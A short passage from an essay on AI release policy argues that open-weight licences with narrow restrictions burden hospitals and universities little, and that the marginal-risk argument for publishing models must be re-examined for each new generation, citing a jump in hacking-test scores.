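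Much of this is an argument for open weights and against vague terms, not against every restriction. A narrow ban on building biological weapons limits almost nothing that a hospital or a university does. Filtering also affects them little if it removes only material they would never use.

The marginal-risk argument also has to be made again for each generation of models. It is convincing for fake nudes, because capable image models are already widely available and withholding one more would change little, but much less so for hacking, where an open model's score on the same test can rise from 33% to 81% in one release. Evidence that the older model added little risk would not show that its successor was safe to publish, and by the time anyone had evidence about the successor, people would already have copies.
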